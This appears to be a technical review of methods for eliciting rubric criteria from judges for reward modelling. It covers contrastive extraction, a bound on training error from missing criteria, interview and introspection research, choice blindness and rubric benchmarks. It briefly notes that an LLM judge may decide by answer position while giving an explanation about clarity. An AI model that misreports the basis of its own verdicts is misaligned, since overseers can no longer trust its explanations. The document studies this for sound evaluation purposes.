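Adding criteria from comparisons raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 percentage points. After a correction for length, the largest gain was 3.5 points, so longer answers probably account for part of the improvement. In a separate run on expert science prompts, accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

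The second row comes closest in this literature to testing whether contrast itself helps. On the human rubrics, an extractor that read one response at a time did almost as well as one that compared pairs, but it did clearly worse on the other two tests. However, it read only responses from the initial model, so it missed the habits that the current model was developing. The comparisons may have done better because they included newer outputs, not because they put two outputs side by side. A fairer baseline would give the extractor single responses from the current model.

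### One pair of health answers

The ibuprofen question from the discussion of side-by-side judgement shows how the methods differ. Answer A is short and friendly. Answer B is longer and more formal, and includes a warning about bleeding in people who take warfarin. Suppose the judge chooses B because of the warning. The entries below are plausible illustrations, not real outputs.

| Method | What it receives | What it might record | How it could lose the warning |
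|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse Constitutional AI* | Both answers and the choice | "Select the response that warns about drug interactions" | Too few other pairs involve drug interactions |
| Movva and colleagues | The difference between embeddings, and the choice | A feature for formality, and perhaps one for medical caution | No feature represents a difference this rare |
| OpenRubrics | Both answers and the choice | "The response points out relevant risks" | The general wording doesn't say which risk |
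| OnlineRubrics | Both answers and the existing rubric, but no choice | "Warns about bleeding with warfarin", or "Keeps a friendly tone" | The extractor thinks another difference matters more |

The first two methods treat this pair as one observation among thousands, so they are less likely to produce a false explanation but more likely to miss a rare true one. The rubric methods can keep a criterion that applies to a single prompt, but they provide little evidence that the judge used it.

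Developers disagree about whether a criterion should be general or specific. OpenRubrics requires general principles, which apply to more prompts, while *QUBRIC* (2026) requires each criterion to contain every detail that a grader needs. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains the rubric writer alongside the model, the share of criteria with concrete expected values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. For this pair, the specific version is safer. A grader without knowledge of the interaction can check for the word "warfarin" but, given a general criterion, may decide that an answer warning only about stomach ache covers the relevant risks.

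If both answers also cite an invented journal article, a method that looks only for differences will miss the fabrication. *QUBRIC* also uses similarities. Its instructions say that content found in both responses is probably essential and should become a critical criterion. This would preserve sensible advice that both answers give, such as taking ibuprofen with food, but it could also turn the shared flaw into a requirement, such as citing a journal article like the invented one.

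### How far missing criteria can mislead training

Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a bound on the damage that missing criteria can do. Suppose that the judge's true reward for a response o is a weighted sum of pass-or-fail criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of them. Let U be the true reward, R the rubric's reward, and

Y = U − R = Σ wₖfₖ(o)

where the sum covers the missing criteria, wₖ is a criterion's weight, and fₖ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not.

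Training adjusts the model's parameters by an average of s(o) times the reward. Here s(o) is the score function, the gradient of log π(o | x), where π(o | x) is the probability that the model gives response o to prompt x. It is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that response more likely. If training uses R in place of U, the error in the average is

g_U − g_R = E[s(o)U] − E[s(o)R] = E[s(o)Y]

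The average of s(o) over the model's own responses is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one and a model can't make every response more likely. Subtracting a constant from Y therefore changes nothing, and we can subtract its mean:

g_U − g_R = E[s(o)(Y − E[Y])]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖s(o)‖²] · √Var(Y)

Since each fₖ is 0 or 1, Y can never be further from zero than the sum of the absolute weights, so its standard deviation can't exceed that sum either. The result is

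‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖s(o)‖²] · Σ|wₖ|

The error is at most the root mean squared size of the score function times the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. Finding a criterion with a weight of 10 therefore lowers the bound ten times as much as finding one with a weight of 1. The bound could be half as large, because the highest and lowest possible values of Y are Σ|wₖ| apart and a standard deviation is never more than half the range.

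The argument assumes that the judge uses every added criterion and that each has the right weight. If the extractor adds "keeps a friendly tone" for a judge who doesn't care about tone, the rubric moves away from the true reward, and the bound no longer applies. The argument also assumes that the judge sums scores across criteria, which a judge who treats one criterion as a veto does not do.

### Criteria that every output satisfies

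If every response satisfies a missing criterion, that criterion adds the same constant to Y each time. It therefore adds nothing to Var(Y), and so nothing to the error, however large its weight, but the final bound still includes the full weight.

The same cancellation happens in the training method that Rezaei and colleagues used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The program samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage:

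advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a rubric scores four health answers 3, 5, 5 and 7, and the judge also has a privacy criterion with a weight of 10. The table shows each score, with its distance from the group mean in brackets.

| Answer | Rubric without privacy | Privacy added, no answer leaks | Privacy added, D leaks |
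|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (−2) | 13 (−2) | 13 (+0.5) |
| B | 5 (0) | 15 (0) | 15 (+2.5) |
| C | 5 (0) | 15 (0) | 15 (+2.5) |
| D | 7 (+2) | 17 (+2) | 7 (−5.5) |

Omitting the criterion doesn't affect training as long as no answer reveals private details. But once D reveals a diagnosis, the full rubric would push the model away from D, while the incomplete one still scores D highest in the group. If the leak is part of what makes D seem helpful and personal, training with the incomplete rubric will produce more leaks.

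*RuACT* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO and measures how common the situation is. It recorded 122,768 cases of a criterion being applied to a group of responses during training on medical questions. Every response satisfied the criterion in 35.7% of cases and none did in another 25.2%, so well over half of the judgements had no influence on which responses the training favoured. *CriPO* (2026) describes cases where no response satisfies the criterion as a failure of exploration, since a model can't learn to meet a criterion, such as saying when to see a doctor, if none of its sampled responses meets it.

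The main argument for eliciting criteria repeatedly is that a list drawn up before training can leave out qualities that did not vary between outputs at the time but may start to vary during training. *RARE* (2026) offers some direct evidence from video-script writing. It continued training the same partly trained model for 20 steps, once with the original rubric and once with a revised one. The revised rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20, a modest gain from a single revision.

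Repeated elicitation can still miss a new flaw until it is common. Suppose 1% of the current model's answers to a prompt leak a diagnosis and none of the control model's do. Eight comparisons then have only an 8% chance of including a leak. The chance rises to 94% when 30% of the answers leak, but by then the model has already learned the behavior.

The choice of control also affects which flaws the extractor can find. In the published version of OnlineRubrics, the set of added criteria starts empty at every step, so the extractor has to find each difference again. Once nearly all answers leak, the previous version of the model will leak too, and comparing the two won't reveal the problem, but a comparison with the initial model still would. Rezaei and colleagues got slightly better results on most tests with the previous version, but those tests were not designed to catch a flaw that spreads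 to every output. A developer could use both controls.

### What the filters throw away

Each of these methods produces more candidate criteria than it keeps, and most keep those that predict choices or separate outputs. Suppose a health judge has made 1,000 choices, and a program counts how often each criterion agrees with the judge's choice.

| Criterion | Pairs that differ on it | Choices it predicts correctly | Correct minus incorrect |
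|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | 300 | 70% | +120 |
| Short | 900 | 56% | +108 |
| Reveals no private details | 20 | 100% | +20 |
| Plainly worded | 400 | 48% | −16 |
| No invented sources | 0 | None to predict | 0 |

Under the rules of *Inverse Constitutional AI*, only the first two criteria would survive. The privacy criterion is never wrong, but it applies to only 2% of pairs, below the 10% cut-off. The judge likes plain wording, but the more accurate answers in this sample were often more technical, and the judge favoured accuracy. A simple count therefore makes the preference for plain wording look like a slight dislike, whereas a regression that included accuracy could reveal it. The last criterion would never be proposed, because no pair differed on it.

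Removing the 10% rule would not be enough, because the ranking also favours common criteria. On 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97.1% of pairs and was right in 57.1% of those, a net gain of about 14 correct votes per 100 pairs. A veto that applied to one pair in 100 and was always right would gain only one.

Later rubric methods often filter directly for variation. *SERPO* (2026) scores a criterion partly by the variance of its scores across responses, scaled to a maximum of 1. If a share p of responses meets a pass-or-fail criterion, the scaled variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0.84 when 70% meet it and 0.04 when 99% do. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) counts a criterion as valid only if responses differ on it and it correlates with correct final answers. *CDRRM*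 (2026) keeps a rubric only if a model using it reproduces the recorded preference.

These filters make sense for training, where checking a criterion that gives every response the same result costs money and changes nothing. *EvoRubric* (2026) removes criteria that every response satisfies, while acknowledging that a valid criterion can become uninformative in this way. But once a criterion is removed, the model can return to the old flaw without penalty until someone rediscovers the criterion, whereas a criterion left in the rubric would count again as soon as one response violated it.

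Filtering principles by prediction also reveals little about how well the full list will reproduce choices. According to *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a principle's accuracy and how often it applies are incomplete guides to this, partly because a list does not specify how its principles combine.

A developer can avoid much of the loss by storing each rejected criterion with the reason for its rejection. Wrong predictions are a reason to doubt that the judge holds a criterion. But the judge may still hold a criterion that was rejected because it applied to too few pairs or because every output passed it, so the developer can ask the judge whether violating it would matter.

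## Whose words the criteria are

An elicited criterion should describe something the judge cares about, but it may instead reflect the elicitor's ideas or a reason the judge made up after choosing. Suppose a judge says they picked a health answer because it "doesn't talk down to me", and the elicitor records "respectful tone". If the judge meant that the answer gave actual doses instead of telling readers to ask a pharmacist, the elicitor has recorded the wrong criterion. And if the judge would have picked whichever answer came second, even the judge's exact words give the wrong reason for the choice.

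### How interviewers influence the answers

In a repertory grid interview, the interviewee supplies the words, but the interviewer usually decides which elements to show together, asks the question and writes down the label. Even so, many users of the method have hoped to keep their own ideas out of the results. Yorke chose it because it seemed to let him study science teachers "without the imposition of my own categorisations and prejudices".

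Kelly used these decisions deliberately. One of his triads consisted of the client's brother, a former friend and someone threatening, because he wanted clients to talk about threat. An elicitor who shows a judge one answer that leaks a diagnosis and two that don't steers the judge towards privacy in the same way. Steering can be useful, but if the judge then mentions privacy, that doesn't show they would have thought of it unprompted.

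Interviewers also influence people without meaning to. Yorke cites research on the effects of nods, smiles and glares, and a study in which people revealed less private information after an unfamiliar man replaced a familiar woman as the experimenter. When time is short, an interviewer may lead people towards an answer to finish the grid. Two of Yorke's 14 teachers at first saw him as something like an inspector, which may have made them less willing to mention trouble controlling a class.

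Yorke reports that Shaw and Gaines recommended using a computer program because it can't nod or glare. But somebody has to write the program's questions, and a simple program can't detect when a word needs explaining. One of the teachers Yorke questioned contrasted activities that "encourage interest" with "drollness". He assumed she meant dry humour, but when he asked, he learned that she meant making science seem like a series of mechanical exercises.

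Researchers may change the meaning again when they merge similar answers. In one study Yorke describes, researchers reduced 198 constructs about universities to nine. He objects that a merged construct may belong to none of the people who contributed to it. For example, if one judge likes answers that "get to the point" and another likes answers that "don't bury the warning", an elicitor might record "concise" for both, even though the second judge may be happy with a long answer that opens with the warning.

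Even criteria that people state in their own words may be new to them. Yorke heard interviewees remark that they hadn't thought of something that way before. A distinction a judge first draws during an interview may be a real insight, but it can't explain their earlier choices.

### Elicited and supplied constructs

Instead of asking people for constructs, an interviewer can give them a ready-made list to rate things on. This is quicker and makes people easier to compare. The psychologist Don Bannister thought it hardly mattered whether constructs were supplied or asked for, because people have to use their own distinctions to apply any label. But the interviewer still needs to know which distinction each person is using. Yorke asked 29 college lecturers which personal qualities tend to go together. For 24 of them, being conscientious had no clear connection with being intelligent or creative.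 The other five treated conscientiousness as a sign that someone was neither, as if the word meant "dull".

Researchers have often compared elicited and supplied constructs by how extreme people's ratings are, on the theory that people use the ends of a scale when a distinction means something to them. In 1962, Cromwell and Caldwell had 44 students rate acquaintances on six constructs of their own and six from other students. The ratings were more extreme on the students' own constructs, and several later studies found the same. But when Warr and Coffman compared 12 elicited constructs with 12 carefully chosen supplied ones in 1970, their 31 students gave about equally extreme ratings on both. Bender suspected that they found little difference because they used triads that repeated two elements, and this led to his experiment with social workers.

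Extreme ratings are a doubtful measure of importance. Yorke suspects that bored people sometimes use the ends of the scale to finish quickly. Some qualities are also best in moderation. If a scale runs from "too short" to "too long", a judge who cares a lot about length will give the best answers a middle rating, and measuring importance by extreme ratings would make length look unimportant.

Yorke concludes, with qualifications, that elicited constructs are better than supplied ones, mainly because the conversation helps the interviewer understand them. Supplied constructs can still reveal something people forget to mention. He cites a study of primary school teachers who tended not to name reading ability as an important factor in the classroom, but generally marked it as important on a checklist. The checklist may have reminded them that they cared about reading ability, or they may have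 marked it as important because it sounded sensible.

Yorke describes how John Olson used five constructs of each kind and kept his own hidden until the teachers had produced theirs. An AI elicitor can do the same and label each criterion by its origin, so that developers know which criteria the judge volunteered and which the judge only accepted.

### Reasons that people did not act on

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have influenced them. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

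Another of their experiments suggests that an overall verdict can affect ratings on separate criteria. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm teacher found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Students who saw the cold teacher also said that these features had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them rate the features lower. A judge who rejects a health answer because of a medical error may likewise mark down its tone, and then sincerely tell the elicitor that tone was part of the reason.

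Nisbett and Wilson also described some of the experiments to people who hadn't taken part. These outsiders' guesses about what would influence someone closely resembled the participants' mistaken explanations. This suggests both groups relied on the same general beliefs about behaviour. An elicitor who knows nothing about a particular judge might therefore list much the same reasons as the judge would.

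The experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also thought people's explanations would sometimes be right, particularly when the true cause was obvious. The direction of the position effect isn't reliable. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people favoured the middle.

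*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. People might observe that process accurately without knowing what set it off. This is a fair objection to calling introspection untrustworthy, but it doesn't help an elicitor much, because a criterion is something that affects the verdict, so the elicitor has to ask about causes.

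### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to make people explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting switches they recognised afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%.

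Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much emotion, detail and certainty as their real ones. Some gave reasons that applied only to the switched photograph, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found that when researchers switched the jam or tea shoppers had just chosen for another, the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

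Trust in the experimenter may be part of the explanation. In three experiments, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because Vogel's thesis at Lund University found that people miss false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it.

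Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card experiment but gave people expert guidance in describing some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the switches. An elicitor who only asks "Why?" may therefore get a much poorer account than the judge could give with skilled guidance.

These experiments show that people can sincerely invent a reason for a choice, but not that they usually do so for ordinary choices. A judge who chose a health answer for its warning about warfarin can look for the warning in the text, whereas nothing in a photograph proves why someone found it attractive. Still, an elicitor should keep the answers in the same positions, with the chosen one clearly marked, while the judge explains the choice. Otherwise, the judge may give a convincing explanation for an answer they didn't choose.

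### How well people know their own weights

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favorable picture of people's self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A panel of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

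The researchers also paid other people to study a participant's choices and work out the weights. These observers did worse than the participants, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson, because the participants seem to have known something about their choices that an outsider couldn't infer.

However, the researchers supplied the nine attributes, so participants only had to say how much each one mattered. The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The study is therefore better evidence for asking judges to weight a list of criteria than for asking them to write one.

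Parents choosing between schools were less accurate about their own criteria in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024). The correlation between an attribute's stated importance and the weight implied by parents' choices averaged 0.39 across seven attributes. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, who calculated a correlation for each person rather than each attribute. But in 16% of the choices, the parents' stated weights would have led to a different school, so relying on a judge's stated weights can produce a noticeable number of wrong verdicts.

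### Nine experts and their stated criteria

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated criteria help a language model imitate the person who stated them. Nine experts in language technology or IT scored business proposals on six qualities, such as innovativeness and market size. They then filled in a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each quality, and why they gave certain scores.

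The researchers fed this information to Llama-3.1-8B through model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a trained model. With background information alone, the model exactly matched between 20% and 39% of each expert's scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left one unchanged and raised one. The changes ranged from +2.03 to −13.34 percentage points, with a median of −2.89. When the experts' reasons for example scores were added as well, accuracy was again lower than with background alone for seven experts, unchanged for one and higher for one.

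The experts may still have used the criteria they stated. The study tested only one 8-billion-parameter model and one editing method, which may be a poor way to teach a model written rules. Some of the changes are also tiny. A fall of 2.33 points, for example, could come from one changed score out of 43. Because the experts described their criteria after scoring, they may have rationalised their scores or changed their standards since.

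One result from the same study suggests that the experts' scores contained useful information. When the researchers put a few of an expert's scored proposals into the prompt, the model was more accurate for all nine experts than it was without examples. They didn't put the stated criteria into the prompt in the same way, so the study can't show whether examples work better than criteria. Another useful test would be to give the model a different expert's criteria. If accuracy fell just as much, the problem would probably be the extra text or the editing method.

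### When a language model supplies the reason

A language model that explains a person's choice has even less information than Nisbett and Wilson's observers had. It usually receives only two answers and a label, and it can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* produced principles that helped GPT-4o predict the AlpacaEval choices even after the researchers had reversed those choices. This was correct, since the reversed choices still had a consistent pattern. But a developer therefore can't tell from a sensible-sounding principle whether the choices behind it were real.

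A quick test is to ask the model why A beat B and then, in a new session, why B beat A. If it praises A's friendliness in one session and B's thoroughness in the other, both descriptions may be accurate, but at most one explains the judge's choice. If it calls the stated winner more accurate both times, it isn't describing the answers reliably either.

An LLM judge's explanation of its own verdict needs the same scrutiny, because it is another output and may leave out whatever produced the verdict. For example, a judge may favour the answer it reads first but produce an explanation about clarity.

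### Checking where a criterion came from

The simplest precaution is for the elicitor to record each criterion's final wording, the exact question and reply that led to it, and whether the judge or the elicitor raised the subject. The judge should then apply that wording to two new answers. If the elicitor wrote "respectful tone" and the judge objects that both answers are respectful but only one gives the dose, the wording needs to change.

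A second elicitor, working separately from the same outputs and choices, can reveal how much the list depends on the first. If both write "says when to see a doctor" but only one writes "respectful tone", the second criterion needs checking with the judge. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two elicitors may share the same general beliefs about good answers, especially if they are copies of one language model. It therefore helps to have a third elicitor write a list from the outputs alone, without seeing the judge's choices. Any criterion that appears on this list too could be a guess about judges in general. (Two models may also read the same wording differently, so matching words don't guarantee matching verdicts.)

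A shuffled-label control shows what an extraction program returns when the labels reflect no criteria. The developer keeps the pairs, tosses a coin for each one to decide which answer to record as chosen, and reruns the whole procedure, including the filters. The program may still return a sensible-looking list of criteria, but the list can't predict coin tosses, so on 100 new pairs, also labeled at random, it will usually match between 40% and 60% of the labels.

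This control is particularly useful when a program tests many criteria and keeps the best. If it tests 100 unrelated criteria on 100 randomly labelled pairs, and every criterion applies to every pair, there is a 94% chance that at least one will be right 60 times or more. A criterion that predicts 60% of the judge's real choices may therefore do so by luck. Repeating the shuffle 20 times gives the developer a rough idea of how well a criterion can score by chance.

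A separate test is to swap every label, which reverses the pattern in the choices, so a preference for short answers should become a preference for long ones. If the program reports that the judge prefers accurate answers both before and after the swap, the program is probably relying on its own idea of a good answer.

The most direct check is to change only the named property and see whether the verdict changes. Nisbett and Wilson did this with an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some of their 152 students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage barely changed the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

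Suppose a judge compares pairs of health answers and explains 40 choices by saying that the chosen answer advises the reader when to see a doctor. The elicitor can add that advice to each rejected answer, change nothing else, and ask for a new verdict. Because any addition changes the length, the elicitor should also test a second version that adds an equally long but unimportant sentence instead. If 22 choices reverse with the advice and 5 with the unimportant sentence, the advice probably matters. An LLM judge can compare each version in a new session. A person may remember the first comparison, so with a human judge it is better to wait or to test the criterion on new pairs.

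| | Changing the property changes the verdict | Changing it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The judge names the property | Good evidence for the criterion | The reason may be invented, or something else may have outweighed it |
| The judge does not name it | A hidden criterion, or a bias | No reason to add it |

When a change to an answer doesn't change the judge's choice, the elicitor should try again with two answers that the judge finds almost equally good. A preference for plain wording won't reverse a choice between a correct answer and a dangerous one, but it may well determine the choice between two correct ones.

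A property that passes the test may still not belong in a rubric. If swapping the order of two answers reverses the verdict, position affects the judge, but the judge is unlikely to want outputs scored that way. Conversely, a judge may insist on "no invented sources" even though edits show they never check the references. A developer who wants to predict the judge's choices should leave that criterion out, while one who wants to score answers by the judge's standards should keep it and have a program check the references.

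## Measuring how much of the judge's criteria was found

Testing each criterion on a list can show that the judge uses it, but not which other criteria are missing. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has the judge's full set of criteria. Developers can estimate coverage indirectly by using the list to predict the judge's new choices, comparing the list with one that somebody else wrote, checking whether further comparisons add criteria, or trying the method on an artificial judge whose criteria they chose themselves.

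### Predicting held-out choices

The most common test is reconstruction accuracy, the share of the judge's held-out choices that the list of criteria predicts correctly. A low score means that something is wrong, but the list can still be incomplete when the score is high.

Suppose the two answers differ in whether they reveal private details in only 2% of pairs. In the other 98%, the predictions are the same with or without the privacy criterion. Leaving it out can therefore lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and only if the other criteria pick the wrong answer in all of the affected pairs. If they get half of those pairs right by luck, accuracy falls by one point. The limit stays at 2 points even if the judge considers a leaked diagnosis worse than every other fault combined.

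A bigger test set doesn't solve this. With 1,000 held-out pairs, omitting the privacy criterion reduces the number of correct predictions by about ten. A developer could notice the difference by comparing the lists with and without the criterion, but only if they already had it. With only the shorter list, they would see an accuracy of, say, 84% instead of 85% and have no reason to suspect that a criterion was missing.

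*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well an incomplete list of criteria can predict preferences. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, with criteria that people wrote for each prompt, usually four to six. Gemini-3-Flash picked the preferred response 56.4% of the time without criteria, 75.4% with two of the human criteria chosen at random, and 85.3% with the full lists. Two criteria therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the full lists did.

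Predictions can be wrong even when no criteria are missing. On 100 of these pairs, people who used the human criteria picked the preferred response 92% of the time, while Gemini picked it 83% of the time with the same criteria. In one case, a model judge noted that a response failed the requirement for complete, usable code, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

The judge's inconsistency also limits accuracy. If a judge gives the opposite of their usual verdict one time in ten, at random, even a perfect list of criteria can't predict more than 90% of their choices. Such a judge would agree with their earlier verdicts 82% of the time, so a developer can estimate the limit by having the judge repeat some comparisons.

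### The case for short lists

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* makes a good case that a short list of preferences is enough for many purposes. The researchers had GPT-4o explain 18,319 choices between chatbot answers, which produced 4,469 different preferences. They merged these into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the choices. Those 21 contained over 89% of the original preferences. Clarity came up in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

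The researchers then showed fifty people some of the pairs, told them which response somebody else had preferred, and asked why, offering five specific preferences and "other reason(s)". The participants selected GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The researchers concluded that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of human preferences.

This is reasonable evidence that a few broad categories describe most of what people commonly like in a chatbot's answers. It is much weaker evidence about rare criteria, because the 1% cut-off removed 209 of the 230 categories. The instructions also asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons, and the 50 participants picked from a list of reasons to explain a stranger's choice, so a person who had rejected an answer for a private reason had no chance to report it.

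The categories are also very broad. Clarity alone covers 474 of the original preferences, and accuracy 248. A health rubric whose only criterion is "accurate" includes the correct dose in a sense, but it has no instruction to check the dose.

### What an LLM judge's criteria leave unexplained

A more demanding test is to have an LLM judge score a response on each criterion as well as give an overall verdict. If the judge reaches its verdicts by weighing the stated criteria, the criterion scores should account for the verdicts.

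Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this with four models. Each model compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted the equation

o = β₀ + Σ βⱼfⱼ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, fⱼ is the score on criterion j, βⱼ is its best-fitting weight, and ε is the part of the verdict the five scores don't explain. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interacted. The table gives the share of the variation in verdicts left unexplained.

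| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These models are old, and newer judges may follow their criteria more closely. But the figures show that a judge with five sensible written criteria can still decide largely on some other basis.

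*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats this unexplained part as "implicit bias". Some of it may be bias, but it could also come from a legitimate criterion that the rubric lacks, from a veto that the equation can't represent, or from chance. A developer can estimate the part due to chance by running the judge twice. If the verdicts from two separate runs have a correlation of 0.80, about 20% of the variation is random, and no list of criteria could explain it. If criterion scores from a third run explain 55%, the remaining 25% is systematic and may come from hidden criteria.

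A small unexplained share doesn't prove that all of the judge's criteria were found. In Feuer and colleagues' data, the scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, as if style and correctness were nearly the same thing. A judge that forms an overall impression and then scores every criterion to match will leave almost nothing unexplained, whatever produced the impression. Similarly, the students' overall impression of the cold teacher shaped how they judged his accent.

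Averaging can also hide the problem. The benchmark in this study normally converts verdicts into Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses. After conversion, the five criteria seemed to explain almost 100% of the variation, even though they explained far less of the variation in individual verdicts. Developers should therefore run this test on individual verdicts, not on a leaderboard.

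### Comparing the list with a reference

Another approach is to have experts write a reference list and count how many of its items the elicited list contains. This share is the list's recall:

recall = reference criteria that the list contains / all reference criteria

RubricBench was made for this kind of comparison. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing any responses. A senior reviewer merged their lists, kept the items they agreed on, and removed anything subjective, ambiguous or inessential.

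Criteria that models wrote for themselves were much less useful than the human-written ones. The table shows how often four of the seven models tested picked the preferred response.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

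Across all seven, accuracy was about 26 points higher with the human criteria than with the models' own. Generating more criteria did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

In one example of what the models tended to miss, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human criteria require the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards a response that assumes 3% and penalises the one that asks. The models also often failed to require refusal when a request was harmful.

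Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured the recall of five ways of generating rubrics.

| Method | Average number of criteria | Recall | Criteria that match nothing in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval's lead may come from the broad criteria that people give it to start with. None of these figures measures what contrast contributes. OpenRubrics normally compares a chosen response with a rejected one, but in this benchmark the models wrote their criteria from the instruction alone.

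The accuracy gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected pairs that would mislead a careless judge. In many of them, the rejected response is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted, or more confident in tone. Judges without criteria were often right less than half the time.

The reference lists are incomplete too. The reviewer removed subjective criteria, so a method that found a judge's taste for a warm tone would get no credit for it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' term for unmatched criteria, "hallucinations", seems too harsh. When they had another model rate how necessary each criterion was, it gave the lowest rating, for invented or irrelevant requirements, to only 17.9% of the model-written criteria, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. Many unmatched criteria must therefore have had some connection to the task.

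Recall also depends on who decides that two criteria match. RubricBench counts a match only if both criteria would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so "is well explained" doesn't match "mentions the side effects". A model does the matching, and people who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 79% of them.

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of matching model matters. They took 1,500 prompts from RubricBench and from HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, and generated criteria for them either as a plain list or as a tree that divides broad qualities into narrower ones.

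| Matching model | Recall of the plain list | Recall of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 42.1% | 43.9% |

Changing the matching model altered recall by 10 to 13 points, while changing the method altered it by at most 5. A developer can compare two methods using the same matching model, but can't compare recall figures from different papers. Novelty, meaning valid criteria that the experts had left out, was about 10% with DeepSeek as the matching model and 22% to 27% with Llama, so even experts' lists seem to have gaps.

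Qian and colleagues also compared rubrics written from the prompt alone with rubrics whose writer had seen responses. A model rated their coverage almost equally, at 1.93 and 1.97 respectively, and each kind predicted preferences better on three of six test sets. This is weak evidence against a large benefit from showing the writer responses, but it leaves open whether contrasting a chosen response with a rejected one would help more.

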